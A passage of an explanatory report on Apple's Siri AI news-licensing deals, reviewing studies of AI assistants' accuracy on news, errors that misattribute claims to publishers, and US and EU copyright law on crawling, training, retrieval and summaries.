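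Apple restored its news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released that software to everyone on 15 September 2025, eight months after suspending the summaries. MacRumors overstated the gap in August 2026 when it wrote that Apple had removed them for more than a year. Users could choose whether to have news alerts summarised, and Apple warned them that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

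A content licence would not have prevented any of these errors. The publishers had sent the correct text to the phone, and Apple's model changed its meaning while shortening it. Siri AI uses newer and mostly much larger models, so it may make this kind of mistake less often. But its task is harder, because it has to find the articles first and may have to combine several.

### Recent tests of AI assistants

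Siri AI is so new that few tests of it exist besides Scire's short trial. The technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on the released version in September 2026. Jason Snell linked to the results in Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) and agreed that the assistant was "quite good" but not perfect. Pogue's informal tests covered general usefulness, and he ran them more than two months before Apple announced the publisher deals.

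Tests of other assistants give a better idea of how often AI gets the news wrong. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood.

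Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Siri AI can hold a conversation but also gives quick answers to searches, so it's hard to guess which result better predicts its performance.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online, and counted 39 major errors in five months (Full Fact, 2026). It chose subjects on which people were already being misled, so the count doesn't show how often chatbots make errors in general.

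The charity Full Fact has also begun a broader benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive civic subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

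Jordaan (2026) described a similar weakness in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*. Chatbots in those audits could get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) is the largest recent test of chatbots on same-day news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in articles from six regional BBC services over two weeks in February. Six chatbots answered every question with web search switched on. They were right 88.1% of the time on average, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6% of the time.

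But multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. People don't give Siri AI five answers to choose from, so the lower figure is probably closer to the accuracy that users of such assistants get.

### The European Broadcasting Union and BBC study

The most detailed evidence about how assistants handle publishers' work is a year older and comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries each put 30 common questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible.

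The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant wrote each one. They called a problem significant if it materially affected the answer, for example by misleading the reader about a fact.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common were sourcing problems, such as giving no link or citing an article that didn't support the answer's claim, which affected 31%. Significant inaccuracies, including inaccurate quotations, affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context.

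Gemini had by far the worst result, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of sourcing. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The four assistants differed little on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have made Gemini look worse. In 54% of its answers, journalists found sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to" a broadcaster followed by a link to another site. BBC/EBU suggested that Gemini might be naming the broadcaster without using it as a source. The broadcasters also have an interest in showing that AI companies mishandle their work, although the journalists couldn't favour one assistant over another because the names were hidden.

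None of these results are for Siri AI, which Apple announced a year after the broadcasters collected the answers. The broadcasters tested the free version of Gemini, which then ran on a model called 2.5 Flash. Siri AI has a different search system, so Gemini's sourcing record is weak evidence of how well Siri AI handles sources.

Assistants were also improving. Among answers to the BBC's questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the BBC's first study (using answers from December 2024) to 37% in the second. No later edition seems to have appeared, and the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

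### Which errors a licence can reduce

An answer can be wrong because the search returns the wrong material or because the model misuses what the search correctly found. A licence mainly affects what material the search can use. The examples below come from the Stanford and BBC/EBU studies.

| Cause of the error | Example | What a licence could do |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant source | A chatbot finds no report of an incident in a village | Supply the report, if a partner covered it |
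| A related source with different details | The BBC's Hindi service put Indians at 7% of merchant sailors worldwide, but a chatbot used an industry site's 10–12% | Add the right article, though the search must still choose it |
| An outdated source | Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing a BBC article from 2006 | Deliver new articles and updates sooner |
| A misread source | Gemini said American tariffs applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items", which its source did not say | Very little |
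| Wrong attribution | ChatGPT credited a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky | Very little |
| An invented detail | Perplexity made up quotations from a trade union and a city council | Very little, unless software checks the answer against the article |

Suzgun and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common these causes are. They found that 38.8% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and another 32.7% because it used a related source with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. These percentages are approximate because three AI models categorized the errors, and all three chose the same category for just over half of the errors.

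These figures support Apple's case, because most of the errors arose before the model had the right article. The chatbots answered 1,497 of 12,600 questions (11.9%) wrongly. If a licence had halved the errors in the two largest categories, the error rate would have fallen to 7.6%. Eliminating all the errors in those categories would have lowered it to 3.4%.

A licence would probably help less than that. It can put an article in Apple's index, but the search may still rank another article higher. For some events, no partner will have published an article. The questions were also about details in particular BBC articles, so finding the right article probably mattered more than it does for a question such as who won an election.

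How much each cause contributes also depends on the test. The BBC/EBU study used broader questions and longer answers, and its journalists found many cases where an assistant cited a suitable article but misreported it. For example, one ChatGPT answer stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had been able to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

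Access to old reporting should help with questions about past events, but it could also add errors because a larger archive contains more outdated articles that the search could return. If someone asks who leads a country, Siri AI has to use this week's report instead of a better-written profile of the previous leader.

Chatbots can answer wrongly because the user's question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues asked four chatbots questions about real events with one detail made false. One question credited the Heritage Foundation with another organisation's estimate of how much of Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, the White House had started or completed. Accuracy on these questions fell to 19–70%, from 88–96% without the false detail.

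Better sources might help with some of these questions. The chatbot that did best, xAI's Grok 4, detected only 59% of the false details, but its search often found the correct facts anyway. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. A licensed article that names the right organisation could help Siri AI correct the user, but only if the model detects the conflict or relies on the article instead of the question.

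Licences with local publishers could improve accuracy most in languages that search systems cover poorly. The chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy on questions in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five regions. They understood Hindi but often answered from English-language sources, citing English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Siri AI doesn't yet support Hindi, but there may be similar gaps in the languages it does support because most of Apple's partners publish in English.

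### Evidence on access to publishers' articles

No study seems to have compared the same assistant with and without licensed news. The closest test, by Suzgun and colleagues, compared chatbots with and without web search. Accuracy on the American and Canadian questions was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it. Current articles clearly improve accuracy, but the test doesn't show whether they need to be licensed.

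The same study offers some evidence about access to one publisher, the BBC, which tells many AI crawlers not to access its site. The chatbots differed greatly in how often they cited the BBC. The table shows their overall accuracy alongside citation figures from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account of the study by two of its authors.

| Chatbot | Answers that cited the BBC | Correct answers |
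|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 69.0% |

The three chatbots that sometimes cited the BBC were also the three most accurate, as would be expected if access improves accuracy. But their models and search systems also differ from those of the other chatbots, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Claude never cited the BBC but answered nine in ten questions correctly, even though every question came from a BBC article. An assistant can often answer questions about widely reported facts without access to a particular publisher.

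In the BBC/EBU study, broadcasters that normally block AI assistants removed those blocks while they collected the answers. Permission alone didn't prevent errors, since 15% of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content still misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies. But the study had no comparison group with the blocks in place, so it can't show whether access reduced errors. Lifting a block for a few weeks also didn't guarantee that an assistant's search index would include everything the broadcaster had published.

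For its August analysis, Full Fact questioned chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles on them. Some chatbots corrected themselves within days, often citing Full Fact, while others kept making the same mistakes. This suggests that a good article can improve an answer once the search finds it. But other outlets may have debunked the claims in the same days, so Full Fact's articles may not have caused every correction.

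### A test that would settle the matter

Apple could measure the effect of the licences by asking two versions of Siri AI the same questions at the same time. One version would search only what Apple may use without a contract, including the partners' open web pages. The other would also search whatever the contracts add, such as direct feeds, archives or paywalled articles. Both versions would need the same models and ranking rules, because otherwise a better model or a preference for partners could be mistaken for the effect of the articles.

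The questions should resemble ones people really ask, and the researchers should choose them without checking which publishers have covered the subject. Using only stories that partners had published would make the licences look more useful than they are. Journalists who don't know which version wrote an answer would check its facts and whether its links support them. To test the claim about timeliness, the researchers could also record how long each version takes to include a new development.

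If 20% of the answers without licensed articles contained a significant inaccuracy, as in the BBC/EBU study, and the licences reduced that to 15%, researchers would need about 900 answers with licensed articles and 900 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

In a third version, researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by giving the model the correct article directly, without any search. Any remaining errors would come from how the model reads and writes, which no licence could fix. If this version were much more accurate than the licensed one, Apple would gain more by improving its search than by signing more publishers.

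Outsiders can't turn the licences on and off to compare Siri AI's answers, but they could run a weaker test when Apple adds publishers. Starting before the new deals begin, they would ask Siri AI every day about stories that only the incoming publishers have covered and about similar exclusives from publishers with no deal. If accuracy rose for the new partners' stories and stayed the same for the others, the licences would be a likely reason. The test would work only if Apple or the publishers said when Siri AI began using the articles, as the Associated Press has done.

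### When a wrong answer carries a publisher's name

The false alerts about Mangione and Littler appeared under the BBC's name, so readers had reason to think the BBC had made the mistakes. Siri AI could cause the same confusion if it cites the BBC or another partner for something the partner never reported.

BBC/EBU cited a separate BBC survey in which 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes another survey, which found that trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. Apple can therefore gain credibility by citing a well-known publisher, while the publisher risks losing credibility when an answer is wrong. Neither survey shows how many people would actually stop reading a newspaper after a wrong answer.

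Some errors could damage a publisher more than a wrong date would. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the "critics" of Hungary's then leader, Viktor Orbán, which would undermine SVT's claim to be impartial. In an answer for Radio France, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical programme as news. Assistants also invented links that appeared to lead to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's site, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles.

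ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened an investigation after a court cleared a man who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun during the appeal. The BBC journalist who checked the answer called it unfair to the police and said it would lead to an editorial complaint. A newspaper can correct its own article after such a complaint, but it can't edit what Siri AI has told someone.

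A toolkit that the BBC and EBU published with the study lists incorrect attribution of syndicated content as a separate type of error. If Siri AI misreports an Associated Press story that it found on a local newspaper's site, the user may blame the newspaper, AP or Apple.

Paying publishers by use doesn't by itself give Apple a reason to avoid these errors. Unless a contract provides otherwise, a publisher would earn the same amount whether or not Siri AI reported its article correctly. A contract could require Apple to pay a penalty for serious misattribution, or let a publisher withdraw its name from answers until Apple fixed a recurring fault. Nobody has reported such terms in any of the contracts.

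Apple has published no terms on corrections either. It did not explain in its November announcement how a partner can report a wrong answer, how soon Apple must act, or how quickly a corrected article replaces the earlier version. A direct feed could deliver the correction within seconds, but only to people who ask afterwards. Someone who had already asked could reopen the conversation in the Siri app and still see the mistake, unless Apple updated the answer or added a notice.

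## Whether Apple needs the publishers' permission

Publishers can charge Apple much more if the law requires their permission before Siri AI can copy their articles to answer questions. If it doesn't, Apple is paying for extras such as paywalled articles, faster delivery and goodwill. As of early December 2026, no American appeals court seemed to have ruled on an assistant that looks up and summarises news, and the European Union's highest court was still considering its first such case.

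Unsettled law also affects the price. In the United States, a court can usually award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work infringed, and more if the infringement was wilful. If Siri AI had copied 10,000 of one publisher's registered articles and a court counted each separately, the minimum award would be $7.5 million. If Apple thought it had a one-in-five chance of losing, avoiding the case would be worth about $1.5 million, before legal fees. That is not far from the $2 million a year that a publisher with 2% of uses would earn from the illustrative $100 million pool.

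### One article and four acts

Copyright protects the wording of an article and the way it tells the story, but not the facts it reports, however much work went into finding them.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a city has skipped safety inspections on a bridge for three years. Its reporter spent weeks comparing maintenance logs, and opens the article with a school bus driver who crosses the bridge every morning. Apple could do four things with the article:

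- **Crawling.** Applebot copies the whole article to Apple's servers.
- **Training.** Apple uses a copy to train a model.
- **Retrieval.** Someone asks whether the bridge is safe. Siri AI gives the model passages from the article, which makes another copy that the user never sees.
- **Showing a summary.** Siri AI answers that the city missed three years of inspections. Anyone may repeat that fact. If the answer also retells the bus driver's morning in similar words and follows the article's order, it may copy the newspaper's expression.

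Crawling, training and retrieval all copy a newspaper's words, so a company that does them without a licence needs a legal exception. A summary that contains only facts may not need an exception.

| Act | United States, early December 2026 | European Union, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Depends mainly on what the copy is for | Depends on the purpose and on lawful access |
| Training | Two trial judges found fair use in 2025, but an appeals court ruled against a legal search tool in 2026 | Generally allowed unless the publisher opts out, according to a court adviser |
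| Retrieval | Undecided in the main news case | May infringe, according to the same adviser |
| Summary | Facts are free, but the law on close paraphrase is unsettled | May infringe if it copies the article's expression closely enough to replace it |

### How fair use works

American copyright law has no specific exception for AI. Companies that copy without permission usually rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the litigation against OpenAI, sets out the four factors that courts weigh together.

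The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A use with a new purpose is "transformative", which favours the copier. Apple could argue that Siri AI is a search tool that helps people find information, while the newspaper could reply that Siri AI tells people the news, as the newspaper's article does. The second factor, the nature of the work, helps Apple a little because factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction.

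The third factor is how much the copier takes. Applebot copies the whole bridge article even if the answer uses one sentence from it. The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work. Lost visits, such as the 38% fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured for Google's summaries, could help the publishers' case. But if a reader didn't visit because they needed only a fact, a court may not count that loss, since copyright doesn't protect facts.

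Two earlier cases show how close the question is. In 2015, the federal appeals court that covers New York approved Google Books, which had copied millions of books and showed searchers short snippets. The court separately found the search function, the snippets and the copies for libraries to be fair use. In 2018, the same court ruled against TVEyes, which recorded television broadcasts and let customers search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. TVEyes was useful for finding footage, but it also delivered so much of Fox News's programming that it deprived Fox of licensing income.

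A Siri AI answer usually shows less of the original wording than a ten-minute clip does, but it can satisfy the reader more completely than a snippet. The answer about the bridge would probably be easier to defend if it gave the finding in one sentence and linked to the article than if it retold the investigation in six paragraphs.

### What courts have decided about training

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in lawsuits against companies that had trained AI models on books. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He thought other authors might win with better evidence.

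The first American appeals ruling on AI training went against the AI company. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Ross had used material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes even though they describe public court rulings. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who favour wide access to their work, thinks this gives too much protection to writing that can hardly differ from the idea it expresses.

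The ruling may not apply to chatbots. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately. Ross also competed directly with the company whose work it used. News publishers can similarly argue that an assistant that answers questions about the news competes with them, although Apple doesn't sell a newspaper.

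The US government supports AI companies on training. In a filing, the Justice Department argued that requiring licences would favour the largest technology companies, which can afford them, and older media groups, which have the most articles to sell. But it limited its argument to training, and noted that each stage of building and using a model may raise separate copyright questions. Apple could therefore cite the filing to defend its training, but it would be of little help on retrieval.

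### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

The most important American case for Apple's deals is the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing it in New York together with cases from other publishers and authors. In March 2025, he let the newspaper's main copyright claims proceed (OPB, *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*, 2025). In August 2026, he refused to let the Times and several regional newspapers add claims that Microsoft was more deeply involved in OpenAI's training (Whitford, *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, 2026).

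On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* noted that the two sides' evidence overlapped little. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles they said the companies had taken.

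Both figures can be right, because OpenAI counted its system's outputs and the publishers counted its inputs. OpenAI's figure doesn't settle whether ChatGPT's answers infringe, because most chats have nothing to do with the news. A count of exact copies also misses close paraphrases and articles that ChatGPT retrieved and used without repeating their wording.

In October, the publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them for answers is fair use, and that they had given no implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). OpenAI argues that the law lets it train on publicly available articles and that nobody owns the facts they report, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI also cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace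 the newspaper's articles.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation thinks OpenAI's training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein agreed, Apple could train on articles from the open web without paying, but might need a licence for the use its deals cover.

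Stein had not ruled when Rijo reported on the case on 2 November, and he seems not to have ruled by early December. The losing side will probably appeal, so a final answer could take years. Apple's multiyear contracts may expire before then, if the signed versions match what Bruell reported.

### When a summary copies an article

Judges in New York have not treated all summaries alike. In April 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) rejected a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, over ChatGPT's shortened versions of its articles. Judge Sidney Stein found the shortened versions too different from the originals to infringe.

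The same opinion dealt with a law against removing bylines and copyright notices. Stein let two groups of plaintiffs argue that OpenAI had removed these from the articles it collected for training, but rejected the claims about ChatGPT's answers because the answers repeated only parts of the articles. If other courts follow that reasoning, Siri AI would not break this law merely by quoting a few sentences of the bridge story without the reporter's name.

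In November 2025, another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, refused to dismiss publishers' claims that the AI company Cohere had produced summaries that could replace their articles. The publishers had submitted examples that closely followed the originals' wording. McMahon did not decide whether Cohere had infringed. By June 2026 the two sides were exchanging evidence, and a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*. There seems to have been no later ruling on the summaries.

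Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* thought news publishers could win by showing either that chatbots use their prose as well as their facts, or that AI output dilutes the market for journalism by people. Evidence of dilution may be hard to get into court. In October 2026, Judge Stein barred the book authors suing OpenAI from relying on a study of market dilution, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The order concerned the book authors' evidence, so news publishers may still be able to offer their own.

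### The cases against Perplexity

Perplexity resembles Siri AI more than ChatGPT did when the Times sued, because it has always answered questions by searching the web. Dow Jones and the *New York Post*, both owned by News Corp, sued Perplexity in October 2024 over both its answers and its copying of articles into a search index. In August 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but that decision was about where Perplexity could be sued. No court seems to have ruled since on whether its index or answers infringe copyright.

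CNN has also sued Perplexity over its use of CNN's stories, videos and images. In August 2026, Perplexity asked the court to reject much of the case, arguing that it is not liable for what its system automatically writes in response to users, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*. If courts accept that argument, publishers would find it harder to hold Apple responsible for an answer that copied too much. They could still challenge the copies Apple itself makes when it crawls pages and builds its index.

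Apple's partners include CNN and several of the publishers that sued Cohere in 2025, among them Condé Nast, The Atlantic, The Guardian and the Toronto Star. These publishers have asked courts to stop some AI companies from using their articles while selling licences to Apple. Winning would make those licences more valuable, because AI companies could no longer use the articles without paying, but losing could leave Apple with less reason to renew.

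### Lawsuits against Apple

Authors have sued Apple over model training, but no news publisher seems to have sued it over Siri AI's answers. In September 2025, the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple, accusing it of training models on pirated books. Two neuroscientists, Susana Martinez-Conde and Stephen Macknik, brought a similar case the following month.

The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers also named Apple in a suit against six AI companies. A California judge ruled that they must sue each company separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. The ruling made the litigation more expensive for the writers but did not address whether Apple had infringed their copyrights.

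These cases show that Apple faces some legal risk from AI, but publishers can learn little from them about retrieval. How Apple obtained the books would also matter. In the Anthropic case, Alsup treated pirated copies very differently from books the company had bought, and a news article that Applebot copied from an open page differs from both.

### European rules and the dolphin case

Article 15 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets news publishers based in the EU control how online services copy their publications and make them available. This right is separate from the copyright in each article. It lasts about two years and does not cover links, individual words or "very short extracts".

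A separate rule, Article 4, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in it. Publishers can opt out, but for online articles the opt-out generally has to be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. Apple offers publishers a machine-readable way to refuse training through Applebot-Extended.

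The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is now considering how these rules apply to Google's Gemini. The case began with an article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, the chatbot described a special pool, gave its measurements and reported criticism of the plan. None of these details were in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). The publisher, Like Company, which earns its money from advertising on free websites, sued Google over this and other alleged uses of its articles.

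On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave the court his recommendation. The Spanish version of the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that retrieving and reusing an article can infringe the publisher's right in two ways. One is getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall. The other is reusing the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. An answer that only reports the facts does not infringe the publisher's right.

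On this view, Apple would owe a publisher nothing in many cases where the publisher loses a reader. For example, someone who asks Siri AI whether the bridge is safe may need only one fact and never open the newspaper's article.

Like Company's own example probably fails the test, according to Rijo. An answer full of invented details cannot easily replace the article, so an inaccurate summary may be harder to challenge than an accurate one. Rijo also reported that the Advocate General rejected two arguments that would have helped Google: that putting an article on a free site gives chatbots permission to reuse it, and that paraphrasing the article automatically makes the answer lawful.

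The recommendation on responsibility for answers is less favourable to AI companies than Perplexity's argument in New York. It would make a provider liable for infringing uses that are inherent in its business model, or that it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar still discussed the questions at length, but warned that some of the views were provisional. The provisional view was that training involves copying, but the data-mining exception generally allows it.

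*Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), which Google funded, goes further in Apple's favour. It argues that training does not in itself reproduce the articles, and that paraphrased summaries within "very short extracts" fall outside the publishers' right.

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of copyright scholars, warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy controlled by foreign technology companies, without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubted that publishers can bargain effectively and noted that no competition authority has found that they can. Apple's rules give some support to that doubt, because a publisher that blocks Applebot also disappears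 from Apple's search results.

The judges do not have to follow the recommendation. If they do, Apple may face less legal risk than some competitors over how it accesses articles, because it says Applebot obeys robots.txt and Siri AI doesn't answer from pages marked as paywalled. Its main risk would be answers that follow an article too closely, though that risk is limited while Siri AI doesn't work on iPhones in the EU.

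A ruling for Like Company would also do little directly for the partners Apple has named, because none of them is based in the EU, though some have European subsidiaries that might qualify. Publishers in countries such as France and Spain, where Apple has yet to name a partner, would benefit most.

### Whether robots.txt has legal force

In the United States, a company whose crawler ignores a robots.txt file does not necessarily break the law. In December 2025, Judge Stein ruled that ignoring the file does not violate the American ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025). Ziff Davis, which publishes *PCMag* and other titles, could still pursue its claims over ChatGPT's answers. A password or paywall is more likely to count as a technical lock than a robots.txt file.

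If a company ignores the file, a publisher seeking higher damages for wilful infringement could still use that as evidence that the company knew it lacked permission. The publisher might also have a claim for breach of contract under the website's terms of use, but it would have to show that the crawler's owner had agreed to them.

Apple says it follows robots.txt, so the main question is whether a site that has set no rules there has agreed to let Siri AI use its articles. In 2013, a New York judge rejected a similar argument from Meltwater, a monitoring service that copied AP's stories and sent excerpts to customers. Meltwater argued that websites had given it an implied licence by not using robots.txt to keep it out, but the judge ruled that it had infringed the copyright of AP, which is now one of Apple's partners. However, Meltwater's excerpts used AP's exact words, while Siri AI may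 rewrite the articles it uses.

In the EU, a robots.txt file can have more effect on AI training, because a machine-readable refusal can remove a publisher's articles from the copyright exception for data mining. But a particular rule may not be clear enough, depending on what it refuses. A rule that blocks one company's crawler, for example, might not count as a refusal of AI training by another company.

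Publishers want Congress to act against crawlers that hide their identity. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would ban disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI. It would also ban using a "stealth bot" in ways likely to damage or burden a website, according to Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*. The bill was still with a House committee on 23 September, and there seems to have been no vote since.

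Two months after the bill's introduction, about 300 media representatives went to Washington to lobby for it. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $53,000 (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*). Representative Laurel Lee, the bill's Republican sponsor, said website operators are "too often left in the dark" about who is collecting their content (quoted in Ripon Advance, 2026, *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*).

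Opponents say the bill would also affect useful bots. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that relied on automated collection and analysed more than 31,000 financial disclosures. A reporter may not want to alert the people being investigated. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposes the bill.

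The ban on posing as a human would probably change little for Apple, because Applebot identifies itself. The ban could still help Apple's partners by making it riskier for other companies to take the same articles without paying.

### Whether licences prove that a market exists

Apple's contracts could become evidence in fair use cases. The fourth factor in fair use is harm to the market for a work, and publishers say that market now includes selling articles to AI companies for use in answers.

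The publishers' best argument comes from a 1994 case in which scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their files. The appeals court in New York counted the publishers' lost licence fees as harm, partly because a clearing house already sold permission to photocopy. The court counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Apple has signed more than 20 publishers, and others sell to OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, so publishers can argue that a market for news in AI answers has already developed. If so, a company that copies an article without paying would deprive the newspaper of a licence fee.

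AI companies reply that this reasoning is circular. A critic may quote three lines of a poem without paying, and that would not become infringement if the poet began selling permission and a few nervous critics bought it. Alsup and Chhabria argued similarly in 2025 when they refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm. The Supreme Court has also said that asking for permission does not count against someone who later claims fair use, so Apple could sign contracts without conceding that it needs them.

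A company may also pay for a licence to get access to material, rather than permission to copy it. The Justice Department noted that publishers can sell access to real-time and paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. If most of Apple's money goes towards direct feeds and subscriber-only articles, its deals are weak evidence of what anyone owes for using pages that are free to read.

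The publishers' argument is nevertheless stronger for retrieval than for training, because Apple's deals cover the same use that a court would have to judge. Payment by use may strengthen it further, because a payment each time an article contributes to an answer looks more like a royalty than an access fee, which a company would normally owe whether or not it used the articles. Apple could reply that counting uses is just a convenient way to measure what the access is worth.

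The contracts would help a court decide between these explanations. A payment for a free article that Applebot could already crawl would be good evidence that Apple was buying permission. A clause stating that Apple does not accept it needs a licence would weaken that evidence, though it would not change what Apple had paid for.
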